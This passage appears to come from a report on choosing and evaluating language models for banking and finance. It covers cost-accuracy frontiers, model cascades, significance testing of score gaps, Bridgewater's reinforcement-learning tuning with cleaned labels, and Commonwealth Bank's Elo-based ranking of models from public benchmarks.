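Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine tests of agents in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The most expensive model was on the frontier for accuracy and cost in only one test. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not make it more accurate. The software around the model also affected cost. On a web-browsing test, two combinations of model and software scored within two points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

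Those models are now old and the tasks weren't financial, but newer results on company filings show a similar pattern. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) gives accuracy, cost and time for 81 models as of October 29, 2026. Of the 77 with a listed cost, only nine are on the frontier for accuracy and cost. The number rises to 20 if speed counts as well. These six models show the range:

| Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question | On the accuracy-cost frontier |
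|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | $4.38 | 16 min | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.44% | $2.00 | 3 min | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% | $0.77 | 24 min | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% | $9.03 | 33 min | No |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.85% | $0.10 | 15 min | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.54% | $6.82 | 12 min | No |

A firm can use the expected-cost formula to choose among the models on the frontier. This means treating the scores as the share of correct answers, which is only a rough approximation because they include partial credit. GLM 5.3 Flash has the lowest expected cost when an error costs between about $2 and $19, Muse Spark Open between $19 and $89, and Gemini 4 Argon above that. Gemini 3.8 Flash never has the lowest expected cost, but an analyst who is waiting for the answer may well prefer it because it takes three minutes rather than 24.

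A frontier from one test may not hold for another. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests models on long professional assignments. On its finance tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate and most expensive model on the frontier, at $11.47 an attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive model overall, was not on the frontier. A bank that had ruled out Opus because of its Vals AI result would have excluded the most accurate model for these longer assignments.

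Some trade-offs are similar across tests. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K3, whose weights are free to download, scored 2.8 points lower than Claude Fable 5, which cost 4.5 times as much. On the Vals AI test, Kimi scored 3.2 points lower and cost $1.91 a question, against $8.06 for Fable. By the Vals AI figures, Fable's extra accuracy is worth the money only if an error costs more than about $190.

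### Sending doubtful cases to the better model

The bank can combine models in a cascade, where the cheap model answers every question and passes those with low confidence scores to the expensive model. The score can come from the probabilities the cheap model assigns to the words in its answer, or from prompting it to check that answer.

Suppose B marks 80 of the 400 covenant questions as doubtful, and these include 28 of its 36 errors. A then answers those 80 questions, correcting 24 of the errors but getting three questions wrong that B had right. That leaves 15 errors, fewer than A makes alone, because the cascade keeps most of the answers that B gets right and A gets wrong. The average cost per question is $0.03 for B plus a fifth of $0.40 for A, or $0.11.

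| Set-up | Correct | Expected cost at $5 an error | Expected cost at $50 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 91.0% | $0.48 | $4.53 |
| A alone | 95.0% | $0.65 | $2.90 |
| Cascade, good confidence score | 96.3% | $0.30 | $1.99 |
| Cascade, useless confidence score | 91.8% | $0.52 | $4.21 |

The last row shows the result if B's choice of 80 questions is no better than random. The cascade is then worse than B alone when each error costs $5, and much worse than A alone when each error costs $50.

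Published results also depend heavily on the confidence score. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from eight models on five general benchmarks. With the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. One reason is that confidence scores partly reflect how hard a question is for every model. If a page of a loan agreement is illegible, B's low confidence may be justified, but A can't read the page either.

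Zellinger and Thomson were less favourable to cascades. In their tests, sending every question to the large model was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10, assuming waiting time cost nothing. The two studies can be reconciled because Bouchard averaged over a range of budgets, including some too small to send every question to an expensive model, while Zellinger and Thomson based spending on the cost of errors.

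Zellinger and Thomson also found an exception, a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B that beat the large model alone even when errors cost up to $10,000. Llama performed poorly on its own but was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results. A bank choosing the first model for a cascade should therefore test how well each candidate detects its own errors, as well as how many it makes.

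The bank must also decide how much doubt justifies passing a question on. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) criticises fixed confidence thresholds as poorly calibrated, meaning that a stated confidence of 90% may not mean 90% accuracy. Its method keeps a set of plausible answers and passes the question on if more than one remains. The size of the set depends on an error budget that the user chooses. The bank should use development questions to set whichever rule it adopts. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of exam grading, cascades cut costs by 49 to 81% with little loss of agreement with human scores. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the savings, and they say that a live system would need separate data for choosing them.

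A cascade can also miss a latency limit that each of its models meets alone. The bank requires 95% of answers within 30 seconds. If B takes 8 seconds and A takes 25, a doubtful question that goes through both takes 33. If one question in five is doubtful, only 80% of answers meet the limit.

### Robinhood's faster planner

Robinhood, a US brokerage, has published some measured response times. Two of its engineers described the work in a talk. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, with a warning that it may contain errors. Robinhood's customer service agent first interprets the question, then plans which tools to call, and then writes the answer. A delay in planning delays every step after it.

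The team first tried better prompts, then added relevant worked examples to each prompt. The examples improved quality but made the prompts longer, which raised cost and latency. The team then fine-tuned a model for the planning stage on about 15,000 examples. That stage now took 1 to 2 seconds, down from 3 to 6. The engineers say the biggest gain was among the slowest requests, which had taken more than 55 seconds, but don't give the new figure.

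They also say that the new planner matched the frontier model at choosing the right tools, but they don't publish the scores or the number of test cases. Tool choice has a right answer, so the team could score it with precision, recall and F1 and compare many versions quickly. The team ran the slower test of the whole agent only on the best candidates.

*Robinhood Transforms Financial Crimes Investigations Using Amazon Bedrock*, an account from Robinhood's cloud supplier, AWS, reports that Robinhood's AI use grew from 500 million to 5 billion tokens a day in six months while its AI costs fell by 80%. AWS doesn't say whether the 80% refers to the total bill or the cost per token. If it is the total bill, each token became 98% cheaper. If it is the cost per token, the bill doubled. AWS also says that Robinhood uses different models for different tasks, but not how much of the saving came from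 that.

Some savings don't require a change of model. Suppliers can store the processed form of text at the start of a prompt and reuse it, usually at a lower price, if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a newer assistant that reuses a median of 98% of its input tokens this way.

The bank could put each loan agreement first in the prompt and ask its five questions afterwards. If reading the agreement accounts for seven-eighths of the price of a question, and rereading stored text costs a tenth as much, A's average price would fall from $0.40 to about $0.15 a question. With the same proportional saving for B, the break-even would drop from $9.25 to about $3.40. The bank should therefore measure prices with the prompts it will use.

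When a firm runs its own model, the cost per query depends on how many queries it handles. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model that finishes an answer in 0.57 seconds and costs about $0.001 a query, compared with $0.02 to $0.05 for the older GPT-4.1. The $0.001 figure assumes 10,000 queries a day on one graphics processor. A bank that kept the same processor running all day for 1,000 queries would pay about $0.01 each. At a credit union, the model resolved 7 more queries per 100 without human help than the model it replaced.

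### Whether a four-point gap is real

The calculations for the covenant task assume that A really is four points more accurate than B. On 400 questions, the 95% interval is 92.9% to 97.1% for A and 88.2% to 93.8% for B. The slight overlap between the intervals is not enough to conclude that the difference could be chance, because bringing the scores together would take bad luck for A and good luck for B at the same time.

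It is better to compare the models question by question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 30 |
| A wrong | 14 | 6 |

The 350 questions that both got right and the 6 that both got wrong don't help to separate the models. McNemar's test uses only the other 44. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to win about 22 of these. With b for A's wins and c for B's, the test statistic is

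(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 = 5.8

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. The exact version of the test, which treats the 44 questions as coin tosses, gives 2.3%. Both are below the usual 5% threshold.

The paired-difference formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an interval of 0.8 to 7.2 points for these results. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would widen it only slightly, to between 0.5 and 7.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when models miss the same questions, but A and B share just six errors. This small overlap also makes the cascade promising.

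However, the test and the interval both assume that the questions are independent, and these 400 come from only 80 agreements. Two bad scans that A can read and B can't could give A ten of its wins. Without those ten wins, A's lead would be 20 to 14, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

If m is the number of questions per agreement and ρ is the correlation between the score differences within an agreement, the margin of error grows by a factor of

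√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five questions and a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows by about a third. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the bank can no longer rule out that the models are equally accurate. The interval would include zero at any correlation above about 0.13. Miller found that grouping made the standard error 10% larger on one reading test and three times as large on another, so the bank needs to measure the effect on its own data.

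One way to calculate the interval is to draw 80 agreements at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap using all the questions from each. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, automates this. Many teams apparently skip such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

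Asking each question several times removes some of the randomness in the models' answers, but doesn't make up for too few agreements. By Miller's sample size formula, the bank would need about 530 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap. With a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 960, from 190 agreements. If the bank were starting again, it would do better to ask two questions about each of 200 agreements than five about each of 80.

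A firm like Balyasny, which scores models on many dimensions, is also more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. If two models are equally good and the 12 tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. The Holm correction, which *evalci* also offers, requires the strongest of 12 results to have a p-value below about 0.004. The covenant result would not meet that threshold if it were one of 12.

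The bank may still not need a larger test. Suppose it has 5,000 agreements, or 25,000 questions, and a mistake costs $50. If the four-point gap is real, choosing B would cost about $41,000 more than choosing A. If the models are equally accurate, choosing A would waste about $9,000. Labelling another 110 agreements would take two credit officers 183 hours in total and cost $11,000, which is more than the bank would waste by choosing A without more testing. If a mistake costs only $5, A would have to be 7.4 points more accurate to justify its price. That is just outside the simple paired interval and near the top of the wider one, so the bank should choose B.

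## Bridgewater: an evaluation that led to a tuned model

The hedge fund firm Bridgewater tested AI models on a set of tasks that decide what its investors read and found that none was good enough. Its research group, AIA Labs, then trained its own model and published the results on June 30, 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes the process from the failed test to the tuned model, including how much each part of the training contributed.

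### Six filtering tasks

Bridgewater's investors receive more news, research, company documents and emails than they can read. The six tasks are small decisions about that material:

| Task | What the model has to decide | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Financial articles | Is the article relevant to a senior investment professional? | Accuracy, F1 |
| Central bank documents | Does the document signal where interest rates are heading? | Accuracy, F1 |
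| Research documents | Does the document help to answer an investor's question? | Accuracy, F1 |
| Recurring reports | Is the report all boilerplate or does it also have new analysis, and on which page does the new analysis end? | Accuracy |
| Document trimming | Where does the boilerplate begin? | Exact match |
| Email trimming | Where does the boilerplate begin? | Exact match |

Accuracy here is the share of documents on which the model agrees with Bridgewater's investors. F1, which Nubank used for its judge, combines precision and recall.

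Investors find these decisions easy but struggle to explain them. One example from the *Financial Times* involves two articles that mix geopolitics and finance. Investors marked the one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant, and the one about a fall in US shares after he threatened new tariffs on China as relevant.

The investors expected a system to be at least 80% accurate before they could trust it in their daily work. The study doesn't explain how they chose that figure. An 80% threshold allows one mistake in five, which is tolerable for sorting a reading list but far too many for the covenant task. It also counts all mistakes equally, although an investor can skip an irrelevant article in a few seconds but may never find out about a relevant one that was filtered out.

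### How far prompting went

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Random guessing would score lower, because three of the six tasks ask for a location in a document, although the study compares the result to a coin flip. The models could do some of the work, and the main thing they lacked was Bridgewater's criteria for relevance.

Bridgewater's experts then wrote proper instructions and changed some of the questions. They replaced the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" with "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". Neither of the original labels fit well for news such as a small company's first sale of shares, which is clearly financial but hardly matters to a firm that invests on large economic trends. Together, the changes raised average accuracy to the mid-70s, which shows that part of the models' poor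 first result was due to a fault in the question.

The team also tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, but it brought no further gain. The best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%. GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 but was only marginally more accurate.

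Bridgewater's tuned model scored 84.7%, and its inference cost (the cost of running it) was 13.8 times lower per task. The study also says that it makes 29.8% fewer mistakes, which is the same 6.5-point gain expressed as a share of the errors:

(21.8 − 15.3) / 21.8 = 29.8%

On 1,000 documents, that means 153 mistakes instead of 218. The experts' instructions and new labels had already cut the mistakes from about 500 to about 250, by the same rough count. The study is mainly about tuning, but prompting removed nearly four times as many mistakes and presumably cost much less.

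### Finding the wrong labels

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models still performed poorly after training on them. The team read the reasoning that a model had written out and realised that many of the labels were wrong. Investors' time is expensive, so the team looked for a way to show them only the doubtful cases:

1. Train a model on the vendors' labels.
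2. Have the model label the same documents.
3. Send an investor every document where the model and the vendor disagree.
4. Correct the label if the investor thinks it is wrong.

Testing a model on documents it has just studied can reveal labels that need review, because models learn general patterns more easily than exceptions. If 50 articles about small share sales are labeled "uninteresting" and one is labeled "interesting", the model will probably label all 51 uninteresting. The exception is either a mistake or a difficult case, so an investor should look at it.

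In a made-up example, 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The model flags 1,800 labels, of which 1,300 are wrong. If each label takes two minutes to check, the investors spend 60 hours checking the flagged labels instead of 333 hours checking all of them, and their corrections reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 7%.

The 700 remaining wrong labels are probably not random. If the vendors' staff marked every central banker's speech as a signal about interest rates, the model would learn that rule and give the same labels, so no investor would see those speeches. Bridgewater could estimate how many such errors remain by having investors check a few hundred randomly chosen undisputed labels. The study doesn't report such a check or the number of labels the investors changed.

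A related project shows why the check is worth making. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model and human experts look for mistakes in 2,500 training examples. Of the errors the model flagged, 90.6% were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors. If the experts had read only the flagged examples, about three-quarters of the errors would have stayed in the data. That model was reviewing examples it had not trained on, so Bridgewater's scheme may catch more or fewer.

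Bridgewater used the scheme only on its training data and took the final scores from a held-out test set. A test set that experts corrected only where a model's answers differed from the existing labels would favour that model.

### How the training works

Bridgewater started with Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The model scored 44.8% before the team trained it further on Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab sells to firms that want to train models without managing the hardware.

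The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model reads a document, writes out its reasoning and answers. In the simplest version, a script compares the answer with the accepted label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. This suits decisions that investors can make but can't explain, because nobody has to write down why the tariff article matters.

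Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) determines how strongly each answer affects the weights. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the two right answers more likely. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.38, because the model has less to learn from a question it usually gets right. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

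GRPO alone raised the score to 73.5%, about as good as a well-prompted frontier model. The team then made three changes.

The first was the order of the tasks. Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. The team tried teaching the tasks one after another, mixing all of them in every batch, and giving each task its own batch in rotation. Rotation, or interleaving, worked best, though the team doesn't explain why.

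The second was a different loss, the formula that turns advantages into adjustments. The software usually generates many answers and then makes several adjustments, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote the answers. To allow for this, the software gives each token a weight:

r = probability under the current model / probability under the version that wrote it

A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 3% has a weight of 3. A few very large weights can make training unstable, so GRPO usually ignores a token once its weight passes a limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the paper that introduced the CISPO loss, reports that this tended to remove words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often appear where a model reconsiders its reasoning. CISPO instead keeps every token and caps its weight. With a cap of 1.3, for example, the token above would have a weight of 1.3 instead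 of 3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for steadier training. Bridgewater used different upper and lower limits but hasn't published them.

The third change was on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player finds out only who won. Ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers, is like watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions a beginner faces. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move of the player's own games.

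Bridgewater's version is looser, because it combines the teacher's verdict on the whole answer with the ordinary reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

Here p is the probability each model assigns to a token, the average is over the tokens in the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the average difference is 0.5, the reward for a correct answer is 0.95 instead of 1. The penalty makes the student less likely to develop strange behaviors that happen to be rewarded.

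The teacher was an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher, but only if it had the best score so far on validation data, which the team kept aside to check progress.

To find out what each change contributed, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Accuracy compared with full method |
|---|---|---|---|
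| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.80% | 55.24% | −39.9 points |
| GRPO alone | 73.48% | 88.95% | −11.2 |
| Full method | 84.66% | 92.99% | |
| Without interleaved batches | 72.18% | 89.01% | −12.5 |
| Without CISPO and its limits | 74.56% | 90.64% | −10.1 |
| Without on-policy distillation | 72.39% | 87.93% | −12.3 |
| With the original model as permanent teacher | 81.55% | 89.41% | −3.1 |

The individual contributions of the three main changes appear to total 35 points, but together the changes added only 11 points to the score from GRPO alone. Removing any one of them returns the score to roughly the GRPO level, and in two cases slightly below it. Perhaps the changes only work in combination. Scores may also vary a lot between training runs, and the study gives only one score for each version. A firm copying the method should repeat some runs before deciding which parts it needs.

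### What the study leaves out

Bridgewater wrote the test, trained the model and uses it, while Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the result. The researchers do too, because their pay depends partly on the quality of their work and the firm's revenue, according to a notice in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the study. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but the study omits several figures that a reader needs to judge them.

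One is the number of test documents. The 6.5-point lead would have a margin of error of about 6 points with 300 documents in total, and about 3 points with 1,200.

Another is how often two investors agree. If they agree on 85% of documents, the tuned model already matches an investor about as often as a colleague would, and a higher score might only mean that it had copied one person's habits. If they agree on 98%, most of the model's remaining mistakes are real.

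The study also gives averages instead of a score for each task, so the model may have missed the 80% threshold on some of them. An investor who mainly wants shorter emails would need the score for the relevant task. The model's F1 on the first three tasks averaged 93%. If its accuracy on those was similar, its accuracy on the other three averaged only about 76%. This is a guess, because F1 and accuracy can differ widely.

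The comparison with frontier models may not be entirely fair either. The tuned model learned from labels that investors had corrected, while the frontier models were given written instructions. The study doesn't say whether their prompts also included labelled examples. In OpenAI's Icelandic test, adding three such examples raised the score by eight points, which is more than the tuned model's lead here.

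The 13.8-fold saving covers only the cost of running the model. The study doesn't report what Bridgewater spent on vendors, investors' time, failed experiments or the final training run.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since the test, in which GPT 5.5 was only 1.8 points below the investors' threshold. *AIA Labs*, Bridgewater's research page, lists no publication after August 27, 2026 and no new run of the six tasks. Newer models may well pass 80% with the same prompts. It is harder to guess whether they would reach 84.7%, because a more capable model still lacks information about which articles Bridgewater's investors find interesting. Bridgewater could find out by running the new models on its existing test.

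### Later work on wrong labels and wrong rewards

AIA Labs followed the June study with three technical projects, two of which help explain why label cleaning mattered so much. Earlier research had suggested that it might not matter. One team trained a model on maths problems with answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5 points of a model trained on correct ones.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and found that 16.4% were actually right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and sometimes the checking software had failed to recognise a right answer in a different format. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers produced a model that scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers. With half the labels wrong, none of the five improved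 training algorithms they tried made up the loss. The loss was much smaller at low error rates, about 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong.

The wrong answers had come from the model's own earlier attempts, so it could reproduce them easily. It received 149% more reward from them than from correct answers and became more confident in its mistakes. Real labelling errors have other causes, but they did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples of database questions and trained five models on both versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected version. Bridgewater's August summary, *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), concludes that changes to the algorithm can't yet replace good data. The experiments cover only maths and database queries, where answers are easier to verify than an investor's view of a news story.

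Work on database queries comes closest to a second test of the June result. The task is turning a question such as "How many customers ordered twice last year?" into SQL, the language that most business databases use. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found at least one error in 61.1% of the 2,500 examples they checked from BIRD, a public dataset. For one question about posts with over 1,000 likes, the accepted query counted posts with more than 10 likes. When experts corrected the examples, 16.2% of their first corrections failed a second expert's check.

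Zhu, Jin and colleagues then trained Kimi-K2.6, another model with downloadable weights. Training on the corrected examples raised its accuracy by 7.2 points, while training on the original BIRD data, which had almost four times as many examples, lowered it by 7.0 points. A bank that tuned a model on its uncorrected records could therefore make the model less accurate.

Even with correct labels, the script sometimes rewarded wrong queries. It gave a reward if the model's query returned the same result as the accepted query, but an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the accepted one. In one case, the question asked for the average order value, and the model averaged the prices of individual books. Both methods gave the same figure because the customer had bought one book per order. A copilot that skips a compliance check and still gets the right number has the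 same problem, but here the training also teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Zhu, Jin and colleagues reduced the reward when a separate program could show that two queries were not equivalent, and they penalised the model for not working through the definitions supplied with the question. These changes added another 2.8 points.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Putting Task Expertise into RL* compares the final tuned model with frontier models newer than those in the June study. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s. The tuned model scored 91.37% at $0.035 per question. When it answered each question 16 times and took the most common answer, it scored 92.97% at $0.56 per question.

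The company says this exceeds the human score of 92.96%. The difference is a hundredth of a point on a test with 498 questions, and the human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so "about equal" would be more accurate. The lead over the frontier models is much more convincing. Unlike the June study, this project also provides the size of the test, confidence intervals, and public data and code that others can use to repeat it. It makes the June result more believable, though it can't confirm the scores on Bridgewater's private documents.

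An earlier version based on Qwen3-235B scored 87.3% on the BIRD questions but only 37.0% on Spider2-SQLite, a set of 135 harder questions. The 37.0% was 12 points higher than the same model scored after training on the uncorrected data.

### A guarantee for documents the model has not seen

A tuned model may memorise its training examples and do worse on new ones. The usual way to find out is a held-out test. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead calculate a minimum accuracy from the training data itself. The idea is that a small change to a model can't store many memorised answers, so if a small change produces high accuracy, the model has probably learned something general. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

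accuracy on new data ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training questions, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model. For an ordinary tuned model, C is far too large for the result to mean anything. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore trained a model normally, distilled what it had learned into a much smaller set of adjustments, and rounded each adjustment to one of a few values. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives the target size as a few kilobytes.

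They tested the method on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. The compressed model kept 84 to 97% of the full tuned model's accuracy.

The method needs far more labels than most banks have. With 500,000 training questions, 64 answers to each, a change of 11,000 bits and δ of 0.05, the formula subtracts about 10 points. With 5,000 questions, it subtracts 98, which makes the guarantee worthless. A bank would do better to keep 400 documents out of training and test the model on them. The compression term then disappears, and the same kind of guarantee requires subtracting only about 6 points.

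Both guarantees also assume that new documents resemble the old ones. That assumption is doubtful for news. A model trained on a year of articles about inflation may be less reliable in a year when investors care mostly about tariffs.

### Choosing between prompting and tuning

Bridgewater followed the order that OpenAI recommends and began tuning only when better prompts stopped helping. Many firms will be able to stop before tuning. If credit officers can state a rule, such as "use the amended figure, not the original one", the rule belongs in the prompt. Tuning helps more when experts agree on the answers but can't write down how they reach them. If the experts disagree, they need to settle their differences before tuning, because the model would otherwise learn from contradictory labels.

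Whether tuning pays off also depends on volume. Suppose a frontier model costs 2 cents per document and a tuning project costs $200,000, including labels and staff. At Bridgewater's ratio, the tuned model saves just under 2 cents per document, so the firm breaks even after about 11 million documents. If the tuned model also avoids 65 mistakes per 1,000 documents and each mistake costs $1, the firm breaks even after about 2.4 million. A large hedge fund may process that many, but a small asset manager probably won't.

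Tuned models are also harder to change. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* raises the question of whether the advantage will last as company filings, central bankers' language and regulations change. When investors' interests shift, somebody can edit a prompt in minutes, while a tuned model may need new labels and another training run. The firm has to keep adding recent documents to its test set, or it won't notice that the model is out of date.

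The original model may also disappear from the training service. By June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had retired two smaller Qwen3 models from Tinker and had to update its published examples. A firm that has downloaded the weights can keep running its tuned model elsewhere, but it may have to use a newer base model for the next round of training. Clean labels make that switch much easier. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used the same corrected examples for both of their base models. Before they changed the rewards, Kimi-K2.6 scored 88.6% on the BIRD questions, compared with 87.3% for Qwen3-235B.

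## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: the case for starting from public scores

Bridgewater compared a few leading models on its six tasks, but a bank that wants to consider the whole market has many more to compare. Blair Hudson of Commonwealth Bank of Australia collected public scores for 288 models from 25 organisations, and in a July 2026 paper he makes the strongest published case against testing every model in-house. He rates the models from those public scores, rearranged to fit banking work, and saves the bank's own tests for the few that look promising.

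Hudson is the bank's chief engineer for generative AI. The bank paid for an episode of *In the Blink of AI*, a podcast on the Day One network, in which he described an internal platform where teams can use models and run evaluations. So the argument comes from a bank that can already test models itself.

### Five objections to testing everything

Hudson objects that new models come out too quickly, that tests are expensive to run and need regular updating, that questions which tell good models apart are hard to write, and that a bank has to check a supplier's security before it can test anything.

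The cost depends on how many tasks the bank has. At model A's price of $0.40 a question, the imaginary bank's 400 covenant questions cost $160 per model. Testing all 288 models at that price would cost about $46,000 for one task and $2.3 million for 50, each time the bank wanted a fresh comparison. Testing five models on one task is cheap, so the cost is an objection only to testing everything, which is all Hudson needs.

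*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer with software that picks each question based on how the model did on earlier ones. After 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 other public tasks with an average error of less than 7 points. When it also took into account how many tokens each question uses, it needed 22,000 tokens to reach that accuracy instead of 141,000. But the software first needed 55 other models' answers to all the questions, which a bank won't have for its private test. An error of 7 points is also too large to separate models A and B, which were 4 points apart.

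The supplier checks are harder to avoid. Before a bank sends its loan agreements to a new supplier, its security, privacy and legal staff must approve the arrangement. If it tests ten suppliers and chooses one, nine of those reviews will have been for suppliers it doesn't use. A bank can shorten the process by running the first round of tests on public documents, since many US companies file their credit agreements with the SEC, but it still needs permission to use the model.

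The difficulty of writing good questions matters less than it seems. Only 44 of the 400 covenant questions separated A from B, so the others were nearly useless for ranking the two, but all 400 were equally useful for deciding whether a model meets the bank's 95% limit.

The bank has to pay to keep its own test current even if it starts from public scores, because it needs that test before it puts any model into use. Screening by public scores saves it the cost of running the test, and reviewing the supplier, for models it would have rejected anyway.

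Other banks have found at least some in-house testing of new models worthwhile. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) report in *How to judge your model* that Bank of Singapore has an automated test of 1,000 questions for know-your-customer work, in which a bank checks who its customers are. They also quote EJ Achtner, head of applied AI at the Canadian bank BMO, as saying "Models come and go, evals are eternal." Neither example contradicts Hudson, because a bank can automate a test for one important task and still be unable to do so for every task and every model.

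### From public tests to banking domains

Hudson starts with 452 public benchmarks listed by LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores. He matches each one to the kinds of work it tests, using 41 work activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A coding test, for example, counts towards "Working with Computers" and towards drafting and specifying technical devices. A test of factual recall counts towards "Getting Information" and towards evaluating whether information complies with standards.

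He then links the activities to 38 banking domains from BIAN, an industry body that publishes a standard map of what banks do. The Loans and Deposits domain, for instance, combines "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People" with the activity about compliance with standards. Because the activities and domains come from outside standards, another bank can check or redo the links without learning Commonwealth Bank's internal vocabulary.

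Each benchmark gets a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the ten best recent models score on the benchmark, so a saturated test gets almost no weight. Coverage measures how widely developers report the benchmark, and recency measures whether they still use it. "Recent" normally means the past 12 months.

In Hudson's example, a benchmark scores 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency:

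0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

This test separates the best models very well, but it gets little weight because few developers report it and their results are old. If Hudson had averaged the three factors instead of multiplying them, the weight would have been 0.47.

### How the weights turn into rankings

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to add up, because 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. Hudson avoids this with Elo ratings, which chess players use. Within each work activity, every benchmark becomes a set of matches between pairs of models, and the model with the higher score wins. All models start at 1500. If R is a model's rating, then for a match between A and B,

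expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

change in A's rating = 32 × weight × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1600. A's expected result is 0.36, so a win beats expectations by 0.64. How much A gains depends on the benchmark:

| Weight of benchmark | Maximum change (32 × weight) | A's gain from a win |
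|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 points |
| 0.054 | 1.7 | 1.1 points |

B loses as many points as A gains. The software goes through all the matches 20 times, because early results change the ratings that later matches depend on. It then rescales the ratings for each activity to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A model's score for a banking domain is normally the plain average of its ratings for the activities in that domain.

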